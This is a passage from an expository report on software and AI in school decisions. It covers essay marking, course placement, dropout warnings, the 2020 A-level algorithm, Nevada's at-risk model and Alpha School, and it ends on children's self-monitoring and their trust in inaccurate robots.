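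Rangel and Davalos estimate that marking 150 essays with an open-weight model costs between 2 cents and $1.08. They suggest calibrating the model first and then sending the essays with very high or low marks to a teacher. Without calibration, the model gives most of the best and worst essays a middling mark, so the teacher would never see them.

### Feedback on practice essays

Software can also comment on a draft without deciding any mark that counts. In another trial that Walker and colleagues summarise, Meyer and colleagues (2026) gave 391 German pupils in grades 10 and 11 feedback on drafts of English essays. The feedback came from a teacher, from GPT-4 immediately, or from GPT-4 after the same delay as the teacher's. This separated the effect of the feedback's source from the effect of its timing.

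The groups did not differ significantly in the quality of their revisions or in how well they wrote afterwards. Pupils found immediate AI feedback more useful and motivating, but they didn't spend longer revising or change more of their text. If the three groups were about the same size, the trial could easily have missed a difference of less than a third of a standard deviation, so teachers' feedback may still have been somewhat better or worse. If it was better, the improvement would still have to justify the hours a teacher spends commenting on a whole class's drafts.

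A much larger trial, by Ferman and colleagues (2021), tested whether adding human graders improves automated essay feedback. It followed about 19,000 pupils in 178 Brazilian public schools for a school year and used an essay-scoring system that predates ChatGPT. Pupils who got automated feedback wrote better essays than those who got none. Adding human graders made pupils think more highly of the feedback but didn't raise their scores further.

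## Studies of automated placement and misplacement

Schools and colleges often place pupils in one course or level if they score above a cutoff and in another if they score below it. Two pupils with almost the same score can therefore spend months learning different things. Jonas's tutor could have used such a rule to choose his starting level on Monday and to list him for remedial class on Friday.

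### Why a good test still misplaces pupils

The reliability of a test is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences between pupils. The rest is measurement error, which includes lucky guesses, tiredness and questions that happen to suit one pupil better than another. A reliability of 0.9 is good. If pupils' scores have an SD of 1, the typical error on such a test is:

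√(1 − 0.9) ≈ 0.32 SD

Suppose Jonas's true level is 0.2 SD above the cutoff. He scores below the cutoff whenever measurement error lowers his score by more than 0.2 SD, which is about 0.63 times the typical error. If errors are normally distributed, this happens about 26% of the time.

| True level above the cutoff | Chance of scoring below it |
|---|---|
| 0.1 SD | 38% |
| 0.2 SD | 26% |
| 0.3 SD | 17% |
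| 0.5 SD | 6% |
| 1 SD | 0.1% |

The test almost never misplaces pupils far from the cutoff, but many pupils are close to it. If the cutoff were set at the average, the test would misplace about one pupil in ten.

Averaging the scores from two tests only cuts Jonas's risk from 26% to 19%. Letting him through if he passes either test cuts it to 7%, but a pupil whose true level is 0.2 SD below the cutoff then has a 46% chance of getting in, up from 26% with one test. As with a mastery threshold, the choice depends on which error does more harm, which can't be determined from the scores.

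A school could let software place pupils who score far from the cutoff and ask a teacher to review other evidence for those who score close to it. If the cutoff is the average score and "close" means within 0.32 standard deviations, the teacher would review about a quarter of the pupils.

### Misplacement in American colleges

Community colleges in the United States admit almost anyone who has finished high school, and many use a short test to decide who must take remedial courses, which cost tuition but don't count towards a degree. In *Improving the Targeting of Treatment*, Scott-Clayton, Crosta and Belfield (2012) studied tens of thousands of students in a city system of six colleges and a state system of 50.

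A placement counted as a severe error if it put a student in a remedial course who would have earned a B or better in the college-level course, or put a student in the college-level course who would have failed it. Placing a student who would have earned a C or D didn't count as an error either way, because people can reasonably disagree about where those students belong.

The researchers could not know what grade a remedial student would have got in the harder course, so they estimated each student's chances from the results of students who had gone straight into it. They also simulated placing students by their high school grades and courses instead of the test, while keeping the share in remedial courses about the same.

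| Colleges and placement test | Subject | Severe errors using the test | Severe errors using school records |
|---|---|---|---|
| City, COMPASS | Mathematics | 24% | 23% |
| City, COMPASS | English | 33% | 29% |
| State, COMPASS | Mathematics | 34% | 27% |
| State, COMPASS | English | 26% | 20% |
| State, ACCUPLACER | Mathematics | 27% | 19% |
| State, ACCUPLACER | English | 34% | 27% |

Most of the errors placed students too low. In the city system's English courses, the test wrongly sent 29% of all test-takers to remedial classes and wrongly let 4.5% into the college-level course. Adding test scores to school records improved placement slightly in the city system and not at all in the state system.

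The tests were much less precise than the one in Jonas's example. Each part usually took less than half an hour, and a COMPASS algebra score could depend on as few as eight questions. The city system's most recent algebra cutoff was 30, a score the test couldn't reliably distinguish from the lowest possible score of 15. School grades build up over years and also reflect effort, which matters in college too.

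Colleges can easily count the students who fail a college-level course, but they never see how well their remedial students would have done in it. Scott-Clayton and colleagues suggest this is one reason colleges set their cutoffs so high.

Better average accuracy didn't help every group. In the city system, using school records alone would have raised the share of Black students sent to remedial English by 11 percentage points and slightly increased severe errors among them. *Improving the Accuracy of Remedial Placement* (2015), a summary from Columbia University's Community College Research Center, suggests letting students qualify for college-level courses through either test scores or school grades. Fewer students would be placed too low, but more would enter those courses and fail.

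### A trial of algorithmic placement

*A Seven-College Experiment Using Algorithms to Track Students* (Bergman, Kopko and Rodríguez, 2024) tested this kind of placement on 12,526 new students at seven community colleges in New York State. For each college and subject, the researchers used earlier students' results to build a formula that estimated a new student's chance of getting a C or better in the first college-level course. Most formulas combined test scores with high school grades, and some also used details such as years since leaving school. The colleges' computer systems could run only simple formulas, which were much less sophisticated than advanced AI.

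The researchers gave teaching staff a spreadsheet that predicted how many students would enter the college-level course at each possible cutoff and how many of those would pass. Staff chose cutoffs that kept pass rates about the same as before, which generally meant letting more students in.

The researchers then randomly assigned each student to placement by the formula or by the test alone. Neither the students nor their instructors knew which method had been used. In mathematics, the formula moved 988 of 5,224 students up from where the test would have put them and 491 down. In English, it moved 3,136 of 6,393 students up and 367 down.

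The share of students who passed college-level English in their first term rose by seven percentage points, from 29%. In mathematics, it rose by about two points, from 16%. Students placed by the formula passed 63% of the college credits they attempted, compared with 64% for the others, so letting more students in didn't raise the failure rate much. The new system cost colleges about $140 more per student, partly because staff had to type in school records by hand, but it saved the average student about $150 in tuition and fees.

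The formula also predicted success better than the test. Among students whom only the formula would have let into college-level mathematics, 61% passed in the first term, compared with 44% of those whom only the test would have let in.

*The Long-Term Effectiveness of Multiple Measures Assessment* (Kopko, Daniels and Cullinan, 2023) followed the students for up to four and a half years. Those placed by the formula remained more likely to have completed college-level English, but the gain in mathematics was no longer significant after the first term. Students the formula moved up did substantially better as a result, and those it moved down did substantially worse.

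The harm to the students who moved down is the most important result for deciding how much authority a formula should have. The formula predicted grades better than the test did, yet many of the students it held back would have been better off if their college had ignored it. Kopko and colleagues conclude that the overall benefit came mainly from giving more students access to college-level courses. That access depended heavily on the cutoffs staff chose. A college could reasonably let such a formula move students up automatically but require a person to approve every move down.

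The trial also revealed a problem with training placement software on past decisions. Colleges normally have college-level grades only for students whose scores on the old test placed them in college-level courses, so the software has to estimate how the others would have done. At one of the seven colleges, nearly every student would have qualified for college English under at least one of the two methods, so the researchers could check those estimates.

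Each model's score is the average squared error of its predictions. A perfect model would score zero, and one that gave every student a 50% chance would score 0.25. In English, a model trained only on students the test had let in scored 0.39, much worse than the 50% guess. A model without that restriction scored 0.23, barely better than guessing. In mathematics, the two models scored 0.23 and 0.22, respectively.

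Scott-Clayton and colleagues had to extrapolate in a similar way, so their English results are less certain than their mathematics results. But they found a similar pattern after excluding students with very low scores, which is somewhat reassuring.

### Passing a course and benefiting from it

Most placement rules are based on a student's chance of succeeding in the harder course. But a student belongs in whichever course would do them more good, and that may not be the one the rule assigns.

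A hypothetical student has a 45% chance of passing college algebra if she enrolls directly, but her college's cutoff is 50%, so she is placed in a remedial course. If so many students like her give up along the way that only 30% ever pass college algebra, the college has misplaced her even though its prediction was correct.

Bergman and colleagues used the trial to estimate which students would earn more credits by starting in a remedial course. They found that only 10% would do so in mathematics and 6% in English. Placing students by expected benefit instead of by their chance of passing would have changed 63% of mathematics placements.

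The estimates come from students whom the test and the formula would have placed differently. They therefore provide little evidence about the weakest students, whom both methods would have sent to remedial courses. Scott-Clayton and colleagues cite several studies in which very low scorers gained something from more intensive remedial teaching.

To estimate how much a course helps pupils, a school needs to compare how similar pupils do in both courses. A strict cutoff prevents this comparison because similar pupils nearly always end up in the same course. One solution is to randomly assign pupils who score very close to the cutoff. The test can't reliably distinguish between those pupils, and after a few years the school would know whether its remedial class helps them.

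### Accurate warnings in Wisconsin

Wisconsin's education department ran a Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023. Each year, the system estimated every middle school pupil's chance of finishing high school on time, using more than 40 pieces of information such as test scores, race and family income. It labelled about 11% of pupils high risk. The labels were only advisory, and school staff could look them up and decide what to do about them.

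Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, checked the predictions for about 215,000 pupils. The predictions were quite accurate. Nearly 97% of pupils rated low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those rated moderate-risk and under 70% of those rated high-risk.

To test whether the labels helped, the researchers compared pupils just above and just below the high-risk cutoff. These pupils are nearly identical, so a difference in their graduation rates probably comes from the label. The high-risk label seemed to raise the chance of graduating on time by about five percentage points, but the margin of error runs from a two-point decrease to a 12-point increase. A five-point gain would be valuable, but even with nearly a decade of data, the researchers couldn't rule out that the system had made no difference.

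One possible reason is that schools didn't know what to do with the labels. The department recommended starting with high-risk pupils but, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), gave schools no firm instructions on how to act on the scores. The paper adds that nobody systematically recorded what schools did in response.

Perdomo and colleagues put more weight on how concentrated dropouts were in a few schools. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. The researchers built one model that used only information about pupils' schools and districts, and another that also used information about each pupil. Of the 11% of pupils scored lowest by the first model, 68% graduated on time, compared with 61% for the second. Either model would have identified pupils who needed help, and the researchers argue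 that finding help that works is the harder problem.

Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that working with whole schools or districts is also "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". But this approach can overlook a struggling pupil in a successful school. It depends on Wisconsin's sharp divide between rich and poor districts, and the researchers warn against assuming it would work in a place like New York City.

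Even a generally accurate list can put pupils in the wrong order. Among pupils whose actual chance of graduating on time was 80%, the system gave White pupils a score of about 0.35 and other pupils about 0.60. Lower scores meant higher risk, so a counsellor working down the list would have reached the White pupils before other pupils who were just as likely to graduate on time.

The evidence from other warning systems is no more encouraging. Perdomo and colleagues cite a federal trial in 73 schools, in which a warning system slightly reduced chronic absence after a year but had no detectable effect on suspensions or low grades. Jonas's school could have the same problem. If its remedial class doesn't help pupils like him, a more accurate remedial list won't help them either.

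### Rules compared with human discretion

Teachers and parents also misplace pupils, partly because they don't consider every pupil for every opportunity. David Card and Laura Giuliano studied a large Florida school district where children had usually needed a referral from a teacher or parent before a psychologist tested them for gifted classes. The district then began giving every second-grader a short screening test and sent those who did well to a psychologist. Many more Black, Hispanic and low-income children got in under the same entry standard, which shows that the referral system had been overlooking children who met it.

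Dougherty and colleagues found a similar pattern in Wake County, North Carolina. In 2010 the county began using a fixed measure of past achievement to assign pupils to accelerated middle school mathematics. Placement came to depend less on income and race and more on academic skill, and more pupils were on course to take algebra by eighth grade.

These two examples are good evidence for using an automatic rule to find pupils whom adults might miss. They are weaker evidence for letting software hold pupils back, because both rules mainly offered pupils something extra, and in Florida a professional still tested each child before the district decided.

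Fair access to a class is valuable only if the class benefits pupils. Bergman and colleagues cite another study by Card and Giuliano, in which a district's policy of placing pupils in classrooms by test scores greatly raised the scores of Black and Hispanic pupils. They also cite research in which advanced coursework didn't change gifted pupils' test scores.

Rules can be unfair too, and replacing one rule with another can help some groups more than others. In the New York trial, the formula changed the share of students who qualified for college-level courses as follows:

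| Students | Change in mathematics, percentage points | Change in English, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| White | +11 | +30 |
| Hispanic | +4 | +31 |
| Black | +5 | +39 |
| Men | +1 | +32 |
| Women | +14 | +34 |

All these increases are statistically significant except the one for men in mathematics. Not every student who qualified took the course straight away, so first-term enrolment rose by only about 14 points overall in English and three in mathematics. The formula narrowed the placement gap between Black and White students in English but widened the one between Hispanic and White students in mathematics.

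Different groups may qualify for a course at different rates because they are not equally well prepared, so Bergman and colleagues compared students who were equally likely to pass at the college where they had nearly complete results. When the test decided placement, Black students were at least 15 percentage points less likely than White students to get into college-level mathematics. Under the formula, the gap was six or seven points. In English, the gap fell from 21 points to almost nothing, apparently because the formula let nearly everyone in.

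Kopko and colleagues found that changing the placement rule had little effect on gaps between groups in outcomes such as completing college-level courses over the following years.

### Starting levels in tutoring software

COMPASS and ACCUPLACER were adaptive tests, in which a student's answers affected which questions came next. Tutoring software can use the same method to set a school pupil's starting level. This method makes a short test more efficient, but the college results show that an adaptive test can still place many students badly. A pupil who takes a diagnostic test at home can also ask a chatbot for the answers and start at too high a level.

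Starting below grade level isn't necessarily harmful. Bergman and colleagues cite a Kenyan experiment by Duflo and colleagues, in which both higher- and lower-scoring pupils did better in schools that grouped them by test scores than in schools that mixed them. The American remedial courses did worse, perhaps because students usually had to finish them before starting work that counted towards a degree.

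Neither study tested software that sets a school pupil's starting level, so they are only a rough guide to what would happen to Jonas. But they suggest a low start matters less if the teaching suits him and he can move up quickly.

An AI tutor can change a pupil's level much more easily than a college can change a student's course, but it needs some way to notice when a pupil is at the wrong level. Teachers can help, as they could with Khan Academy's automatic starting levels in Tennessee. The software could also give the pupil five questions from the next level every two weeks and move the pupil up after at least four correct answers.

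If Jonas were ready and would get 80% of such questions right, he would have a 74% chance of moving up at the first check and a 93% chance of doing so by the second. A pupil who would get only 30% right would have about a 6% chance of moving up by luck within two checks. Each check would take a few minutes, far less time than a term of fractions that Jonas can already do.

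## Cases in which schools and exam bodies relied on software

School systems and exam bodies have sometimes let software make a decision about thousands of pupils at once. The first three cases below involve an exam formula, an essay marker and a risk score, and only the fourth involves an AI tutor. But all four concern decisions like those in Jonas's week, such as what mark his work gets, what he has to do next and whether he gets extra help.

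### England's A-level grades in 2020

England cancelled its summer exams in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Students still needed A-level grades to get into university, so the exam boards calculated them with a statistical formula designed by Ofqual, the exams regulator.

Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains the method. For each subject, teachers estimated the grade each student would most likely have got, and ranked the students. The formula then predicted how many of each grade the school should get, using the school's past results in that subject. It adjusted the prediction if the 2020 students' earlier results were stronger or weaker than those of previous students.

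Suppose the formula predicts two As, six Bs, eight Cs and four Ds for a chemistry class of 20. The top two students in the teacher's ranking get As, the next six get Bs, and so on. If the teacher estimated five As, the students ranked third, fourth and fifth drop to a B, however good their work was. The teacher could have kept one of them at an A only by ranking her in the top two, which would have moved a classmate down to a B.

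Past results are a poor guide to how a very small class will do. If each student has a one-in-four chance of an A, a class of four has a 32% chance of no As and a 26% chance of two or more. In a group of 100, the share of As will usually be between 16% and 34%. Ofqual therefore gave more weight to teachers' estimates where a school had fewer than 15 students in a subject, based on entries that year and in earlier years. Teachers' estimates were generous, so this helped students in small classes. Private schools have more of these classes, so a sensible statistical choice looked like favouritism, although Ofqual's own analysis found no evidence of bias against any group of students.

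According to news reports on results day, about 39% of A-level grades were below the teacher's estimate. Ofqual reported that 96.4% of grades were within one grade of the estimate. The figures are compatible because most reductions were by one grade, but a student can lose a university place over a drop that small.

Ofqual had good reason not to accept teachers' grade estimates unchanged. The estimates would have raised the share of grades at B or above from 51.1% in 2019 to 65%. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had estimated how students would do on a good day. Some schools were more generous than others, so students with cautious teachers would have lost out.

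The formula had also done fairly well in a test on 2019 data, placing more than 90% of students within one grade of their real result in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. But coming within one grade is a weak standard, as it is in essay marking. Teachers hadn't submitted rankings in 2019, so the test couldn't include their ranking errors.

The students noticed the problem when they opened their results on 13 August. They couldn't challenge a teacher's ranking, and they could appeal against the calculation only through their school. They could sit an exam in the autumn, but that was too late for most university courses starting that year.

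The government abandoned the calculated grades on 17 August (*Awarding qualifications in summer 2020*, 2020). Students instead received the higher of their teacher's grade and the calculated grade (*Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020). This helped the students whose grades the calculation had lowered, but it also produced the grade inflation that Ofqual had tried to prevent.

The A-level formula used ordinary statistics and did no teaching, but tutoring software also judges new pupils partly by how earlier pupils did. With knowledge tracing, a pupil's own answers soon outweigh that starting estimate. The A-level formula had no exam answers from the students it was grading, so what should have been a starting guess became the final grade. An AI tutor would make a similar mistake if it set a pupil's level from the results of other pupils at the school and rarely revised it.

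### Massachusetts essays in 2025

Massachusetts uses software to score most of the English essays in its annual state tests, known as MCAS. The Massachusetts Board of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Update on Automated Test Scoring* (2019) names faster results for pupils, parents and schools as the potential benefit.

*Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, a guide from the Massachusetts education department (DESE), describes how the state uses software to score student essays. Trained people score thousands of essays, and the software uses these to score the rest. A person scores any essay the software can't. In grades 3 to 8, the software gives the first score and people re-read 10% of the essays. In grade 10, a person also scores every essay.

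In 2025, a technical fault led to wrong scores on about 1,400 of 750,000 MCAS essays, Boston.com reported in *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). An elementary school teacher in Lowell noticed in mid-July that some pupils' scores didn't fit their essays. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, re-read three of the essays. Two of the scores seemed to be off, one by one point and the other by two. The third essay had scored zero out of seven, and Crocker-Roberge gave it a six.

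The routine re-reading could have exposed the fault earlier. If the fault affected essays in grades 3 to 8 at random, people would have re-read about 140 of the affected essays. But those 140 would have been scattered among tens of thousands of other re-readings, and human and automated scores often differ by a point anyway, so the average rate of agreement would hardly have changed. Having a person read every full-length essay that the software scored zero would have been a better way to catch the worst error in Lowell.

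The state did provide some recourse. Each year it sends districts preliminary results and gives them time to report problems before families get the full reports in the autumn. After Lowell's report, the testing contractor, Cognia, investigated and had the affected essays rescored, and the state says the problem was resolved in early August. (The state also said that the fault affected an average of one or two students in each of 145 districts. That is hard to reconcile with 1,400 essays, which would be nearly ten per district.)

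Crocker-Roberge welcomed the speed of automated scoring, but suggested that having people re-read 10% of essays may not be enough for results this important.

The state still uses the software. Massachusetts DESE's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Revised Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System*, updated on 19 November 2026, says that software and people will also share the scoring of a new, shorter kind of writing question from spring 2027. Pupils in grades 3 to 5 will answer two of these instead of writing an essay. Schools can see individual pupils' essays on released questions, but the department won't release individual answers to the new questions. The Lowell essay was marked out of seven, the scale for grades 3 to 5, so a teacher with the same suspicion in 2027 may not be able to check the score against the pupil's answer.

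### Nevada's definition of a pupil at risk

Nevada gives school districts extra money for pupils it considers at risk, whom it used to identify by family income. Educate Nevada Now's *A Quiet Regulatory Change Could Hurt Nevada’s Most Vulnerable Students* points out two problems with that measure: many families of high school pupils don't apply for free or cheaper lunches even if they qualify, and pupils can be at risk for reasons other than poverty.

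In its 2023 education budget, Nevada switched to a machine-learning model from the company Infinite Campus for its funding formula. The model uses 75 inputs, including grades, test scores and attendance, to predict whether a pupil will graduate, according to New America's *When Students Get Lost in the Algorithm* (2024). WestEd (2025), a research organisation that reviewed the system, says Nevada was the first state to use machine learning this way in a funding formula.

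The model gives each pupil a score from 50 to 150, and lower scores mean higher risk. Education Week (2024) reports that the score can change daily, but only the score on 1 October counts for funding. For each pupil in the high-risk or medium-risk category on that day, the district gets an extra 35 cents per dollar of basic funding. The cutoff was 72, or about the 20th percentile, according to The Nevada Independent. The number of at-risk pupils fell from more than 270,000 under the income measure to about 63,000.

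The model was not the only cause of that fall. It ranked the pupils, but people set the cutoff for funding. Over half of Nevada's pupils had counted as low-income, so a cutoff near the 20th percentile would have sharply reduced the number whichever model ranked them. The state also wanted to concentrate its money on the neediest pupils, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald.

School leaders noticed how few of their pupils qualified. One charter school in Henderson had more than 250 low-income pupils and about a dozen homeless ones, but the model identified none as at risk. The school's principal, David Fossett, called the result "a shock" and said the school still didn't really know how the system worked.

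The calculation may have been correct. The model predicts graduation, and a poor child with good grades and attendance may well be likely to graduate. Whether that child should bring the school extra money depends on what the money is for, and a more accurate model would not settle that.

The software company kept its algorithm secret. Schools didn't know how it weighed its 75 inputs, so they had little practical means of showing that it had misjudged a pupil. Great Basin Sun's *Lawmaker questions why state is using secret algorithm* reports that the inputs included immigrant status and changes of home address. According to Educate Nevada Now's *Finally, A Review of At-Risk*, race and gender were also inputs, and school leaders worried that girls didn't qualify when boys with identical risk factors did. Girls graduate at higher rates, so using gender may make the predictions more accurate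 on average while still treating a boy and a girl with the same record differently.

WestEd's review was more favourable, finding that the score closely matched other signs of need, such as being in foster care or having a special education plan, and targeted need more precisely. However, the pupils who qualified changed from year to year, which made it harder for schools to budget. In schools that used the money for extra help, mathematics and English results improved overall, but at-risk pupils gained less. Schools also face an awkward incentive, since improving pupils' grades and attendance may raise their scores above the cutoff and cause the school to lose the money.

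Nevada was still using the score when WestEd published its review in October 2025. As with Wisconsin's early-warning system, schools had a better list of pupils but still had to work out how to help them.

### Alpha School's daily goals

Alpha School, an American chain of private schools, has delegated most of its academic teaching to software. It had about 1,500 pupils on roughly 50 campuses in autumn 2026, according to *Wealthy parents pay $75,000 for Alpha's two-hour AI school day* (Arshad, 2026). Pupils are supposed to finish their academic work in two hours and spend the rest of the day on workshops. Adults called guides motivate them but don't plan lessons or mark homework.

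Alpha's platform, TimeBack, uses various educational apps to give each pupil a daily set of activities at their current level (Piper, 2026, *Why parents love a school with bogus numbers*). It isn't necessarily an LLM tutor. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Review*, a parent's generally favourable account from 2025, says the platform the children used contained no generative AI and compares it to a spreadsheet checklist that brings back old material at intervals. Alpha's chief learning scientist, Carl Hendrick, said in Krudy and Miller's *Can AI Teach a Day's Lessons in Two Hours?* that the system also records whether pupils pause or guess.

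Randolph writes in *Alpha School's AI teaching model is expanding. Does it work?* that pupils who miss their benchmarks work for longer than two hours. The software's goals can therefore determine how much of the day a child has left for anything else.

Parents were among the first to report problems. *What if I told you this school had no teachers?*, by CNN's Serfaty, Gaudino and Robertson, reports that about half a dozen families raised concerns at the Brownsville, Texas, campus in the 2023–24 school year. Some parents said their children stayed up late or worked extra hours to improve their numbers, sometimes with anxiety and tears. Jessica Lopez's two daughters met their targets on paper, but she told CNN they turned out to be behind when she moved them to a public school.

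Another Brownsville parent, Jennifer Gabler, said her three children had thrived and that the youngest's reading improved enormously within weeks. But she still saw a place for a teacher who could help when a child got stuck. She said Alpha had a strict policy against guides teaching academic subjects, and that the guides encouraged struggling children to work things out themselves, often with YouTube or Google.

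Former employees told the news site 404 Media that Alpha's AI produced faulty lesson plans. Arshad reports that, according to internal documents, the plans sometimes did "more harm than good". WFAE's *Investigation finds faulty lesson plans and unhappy students* (2026) adds that some multiple-choice questions were illogical. Two former guides told CNN that their contracts included non-disclosure agreements, which Alpha says protect proprietary information. Such agreements may also make it harder for outsiders to learn about mistakes.

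Alpha called the claims in the 404 Media report inaccurate and misleading, and denied any link between its schools and anxiety. It told CNN that Brownsville's early model, which combined school with homeschooling, was "confusing and ineffective" and is nothing like the school today. It also said pupils have access to qualified specialists in areas such as reading and handwriting. According to the Texas Tribune (2026), Alpha said it had given Wired, which published similar accounts, documents contradicting the magazine's central claims. Alpha didn't share these with the Tribune, saying some of its strongest evidence involved children's private records.

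The Brownsville parents could complain to the school, and several eventually withdrew their children. Leaving is a real recourse, but parents need to notice the problem and have another school to go to. Lopez found out how far behind her daughters were only after she had withdrawn them.

#### What the results show

Alpha says its pupils learn twice as fast as others, based on the MAP Growth test. Piper explains why this number can mislead. If a typical third-grader is expected to gain seven points between tests, a gain of 14 counts as "2x growth". But strong ninth-grade readers are expected to gain only 0.23 points in a year, so a gain of two points, well within normal random variation, counts as about 9x. Averaging that pupil with one who made the expected progress gives 5x.

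Even by its own measure, Alpha often misses its 2x goal. Internal data first reported by The New York Times show that 42% of pupils met it in both mathematics and reading. Among pupils who started at or below the national median in mathematics, 37% met the goal in that subject, compared with about half of all pupils up to eighth grade. A pupil can miss the goal and still learn a lot, since even one and a half times the expected gain falls short of it. But Alpha's pupils come from families who chose the school, most of whom can afford high fees, and these pupils might have made good progress at other schools too.

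No independent trial of Alpha's model had appeared by late 2026. The best outside evidence comes from state tests at two public charter schools that used it. Unbound Academy, an online school in Arizona, can't select its pupils as Alpha's private campuses do. Meyer, in *Does Alpha School Work for Regular Kids?*, compared its first-year results with the targets in its application:

| Subject | Target for pupils reaching proficiency | Actual result | Arizona average |
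|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60% | 10% | 34% |
| English | 65% | 28% | 42% |

Meyer works for Amplify, another education company, but the Texas Tribune reports the same targets and results. The results are bad, though they don't show how much pupils learned during the year. Meyer acknowledges that the pupils may have started further behind than the application assumed.

The other school, Texas Preparatory School in Austin, was already at risk of closure when it began working with Alpha. An Alpha leader told state officials that the share of pupils passing state exams had risen to between 50% and 60%. According to the Texas Tribune, the published pass rate rose only from 19% to 21%, while the share working at grade level fell from 10% to zero. During the partnership, the state decided to close the school, which could have affected the results, so they are weak evidence that the software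 did harm. They are still strong evidence against the improvement Alpha described.

These results have not stopped Alpha's expansion. The Texas State Board of Education rejected its charter application by ten votes to three in 2025. Churchill (2026) reports in *Texas’ Education Board Raised Questions About an AI Learning Tool* that three months later the state's education commissioner was discussing the use of Alpha's software in public schools. By November 2026, more than 2,600 public school pupils in Texas and South Carolina were using the platform. Houston's superintendent, whose district is testing it in two schools, said pupils had spent more time on the apps than planned, which cut into other activities.

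### Errors that nobody reports

These four cases can't show how often such failures happen, because reporters are drawn to a school whose list of at-risk pupils is surprisingly empty, but not to one whose list looks about right. Only the Massachusetts case has both a clear count of errors and a total, and its error rate of about 0.2% covers just one technical fault, excluding essays that the software misjudged while working normally.

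People are also more likely to report errors that lower a score than errors that raise it. The A-level students complained about grades that were too low, and the Lowell teacher noticed an essay with a zero. A parent is unlikely to call the school about an essay that scored six and deserved two.

Teachers' mistakes are even harder to count. A teacher who underestimates one pupil usually leaves no record that an outsider could check, and the mistake won't make the news. Teachers' grade estimates in England in 2020 are a rare exception. Ofqual collected them nationally and could see that they were too high on average, but it couldn't tell which students' estimates were wrong.

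Large scoring errors also happened long before exam bodies used modern AI. In 2006, the College Board admitted that more than 4,000 students had received wrong scores on the SAT, the American college entrance exam (Honawar, 2006, *College Board Finds More SAT-Score Errors; Vows Policy Changes*). More recently, Texas corrected test scores and raised the ratings of nine schools and five districts. A state spokesperson told The Texas Tribune that the state's automated scoring engine had graded none of the answers involved.

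One software fault that affects thousands of pupils is more visible than thousands of separate mistakes by teachers. News reports may therefore make software look worse than teachers even where it makes fewer mistakes. A fair comparison would require independent checks on random samples of decisions by software and by teachers, including decisions nobody complained about.

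## What children can understand, choose and contest

In most of the cases above, adults found the mistake: a teacher in Lowell, parents in Brownsville, principals in Nevada. The A-level students found theirs themselves, but they were about 18 and the results were front-page news. A younger pupil with an AI tutor has to judge when to ask for help, whether they have understood a topic, and whether the program has misjudged them. Children develop these abilities at different ages.

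### Knowing what they don't know

Children act on uncertainty long before they can describe it. *When children can explain why they believe a claim* cites an experiment in which 20-month-olds asked for help when they weren't sure where a toy was hidden. In *Uncertainty Monitoring by Young Children in a Computerized Task*, Beran, Decker and colleagues (2012) had young children decide whether a colour was more pink or more blue, and let them ask for help. The children asked for help most often with the shades nearest the middle, which were the hardest.

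But unlike a colour halfway between pink and blue, a fraction problem may not look hard. If Jonas believes he should add the tops and then the bottoms, he will confidently answer 2/5 for 1/2 + 1/3 and have no reason to press the hint button.

Young children also don't reliably act on the gaps they report in their knowledge. In *Children's subjective uncertainty-driven sampling behaviour*, children and adults learned names for unfamiliar objects, said which names they knew, and then chose objects to find out about. Five-year-olds chose objects whose names they said they knew as often as objects whose names they said they didn't. Children aged six to nine, like adults, mostly chose objects whose names they said they didn't know.

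Four- and five-year-olds expect to do far better on tasks than they actually do. In *Young children's overestimation of performance*, Chinese and Dutch children of that age predicted an average score of 6.4 on a memory task and got 4.0. On a movement task, they predicted about double what they managed. Preschoolers stay overconfident even over several rounds of testing, according to the review of earlier work in *Anchoring Effect of Performance Feedback on Accuracy of Metacognitive Monitoring*.

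Primary school pupils' main weakness is confidence in wrong answers. *Development of Children's monitoring and control when learning from texts* summarises research in which younger primary pupils stopped studying too soon, didn't go back to material they needed to repeat, and stuck with wrong answers. In one study it cites, 11-year-olds' confidence in their answers to a general knowledge test was a better guide to which answers were right than the confidence of eight- and nine-year-olds.

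Recognising a doubtful answer and acting on that doubt seem to be separate skills. In a study described in *Metacognitive Monitoring of Text Comprehension*, nine- and 11-year-olds judged their answers about equally well, but the 11-year-olds were better at withdrawing the wrong ones. Even at the end of primary school, children have trouble telling "very unsure" from "somewhat unsure" (reviewed in *Developmental Improvements and Persisting Difficulties in Children's Metacognitive Monitoring and Control Skills*). A tutor that asks a ten-year-old to rate their confidence on a fine scale will therefore get mostly noise.

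At 12, Jonas is past the worst of this. But children's ability to judge their own knowledge is tied to particular kinds of task until somewhere between the ages of eight and 15, so he could judge his reading accurately and still misjudge how well he understands fractions.

Software can make these judgements easier. Children as young as six judge their memory better after a delay than straight after learning, so a program would probably get a more accurate answer if it asked Jonas about Monday's topic on Wednesday rather than at the end of Monday's lesson. *Stop and think* found that extra time also helps young children, which suggests that some of their overconfidence comes from haste.

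There is little reason to leave a child's overconfidence alone for the child's own good. Some psychologists thought overconfidence might be useful because a 2007 study seemed to show that very overconfident children learned more. But a reanalysis, reported in the Association for Psychological Science's *Inflated Confidence May Not Give Children a Learning Advantage After All*, found that those children had started with lower scores and then caught up. When the researchers simulated children whose overconfidence had no effect on learning, the 2007 method still made the very overconfident ones appear to learn more.

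### Trust in a machine that has been wrong

The most informative experiment on this is in *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults* (Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024). In it, 168 American children aged four to seven played a word-guessing game over Zoom with a partner on video, either a small humanoid robot or a woman. In each of eight rounds, the child saw a strange object and three made-up names, heard the partner's guess and then chose a name. The partner was right in the first four rounds and wrong in the last four. A child guessing at random would have matched the partner's choice about 33% of the time.

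| Point in the game | Children who chose the partner's answer |
|---|---|
| Before the partner had been right or wrong | 61% |
| After one wrong answer | 57% to 68% |
| After two wrong answers | 7% to 43% |
| After three wrong answers | 11% to 25% |

(The ranges cover groups with different partners, who admitted the mistake, apologised for it or gloated about it.)

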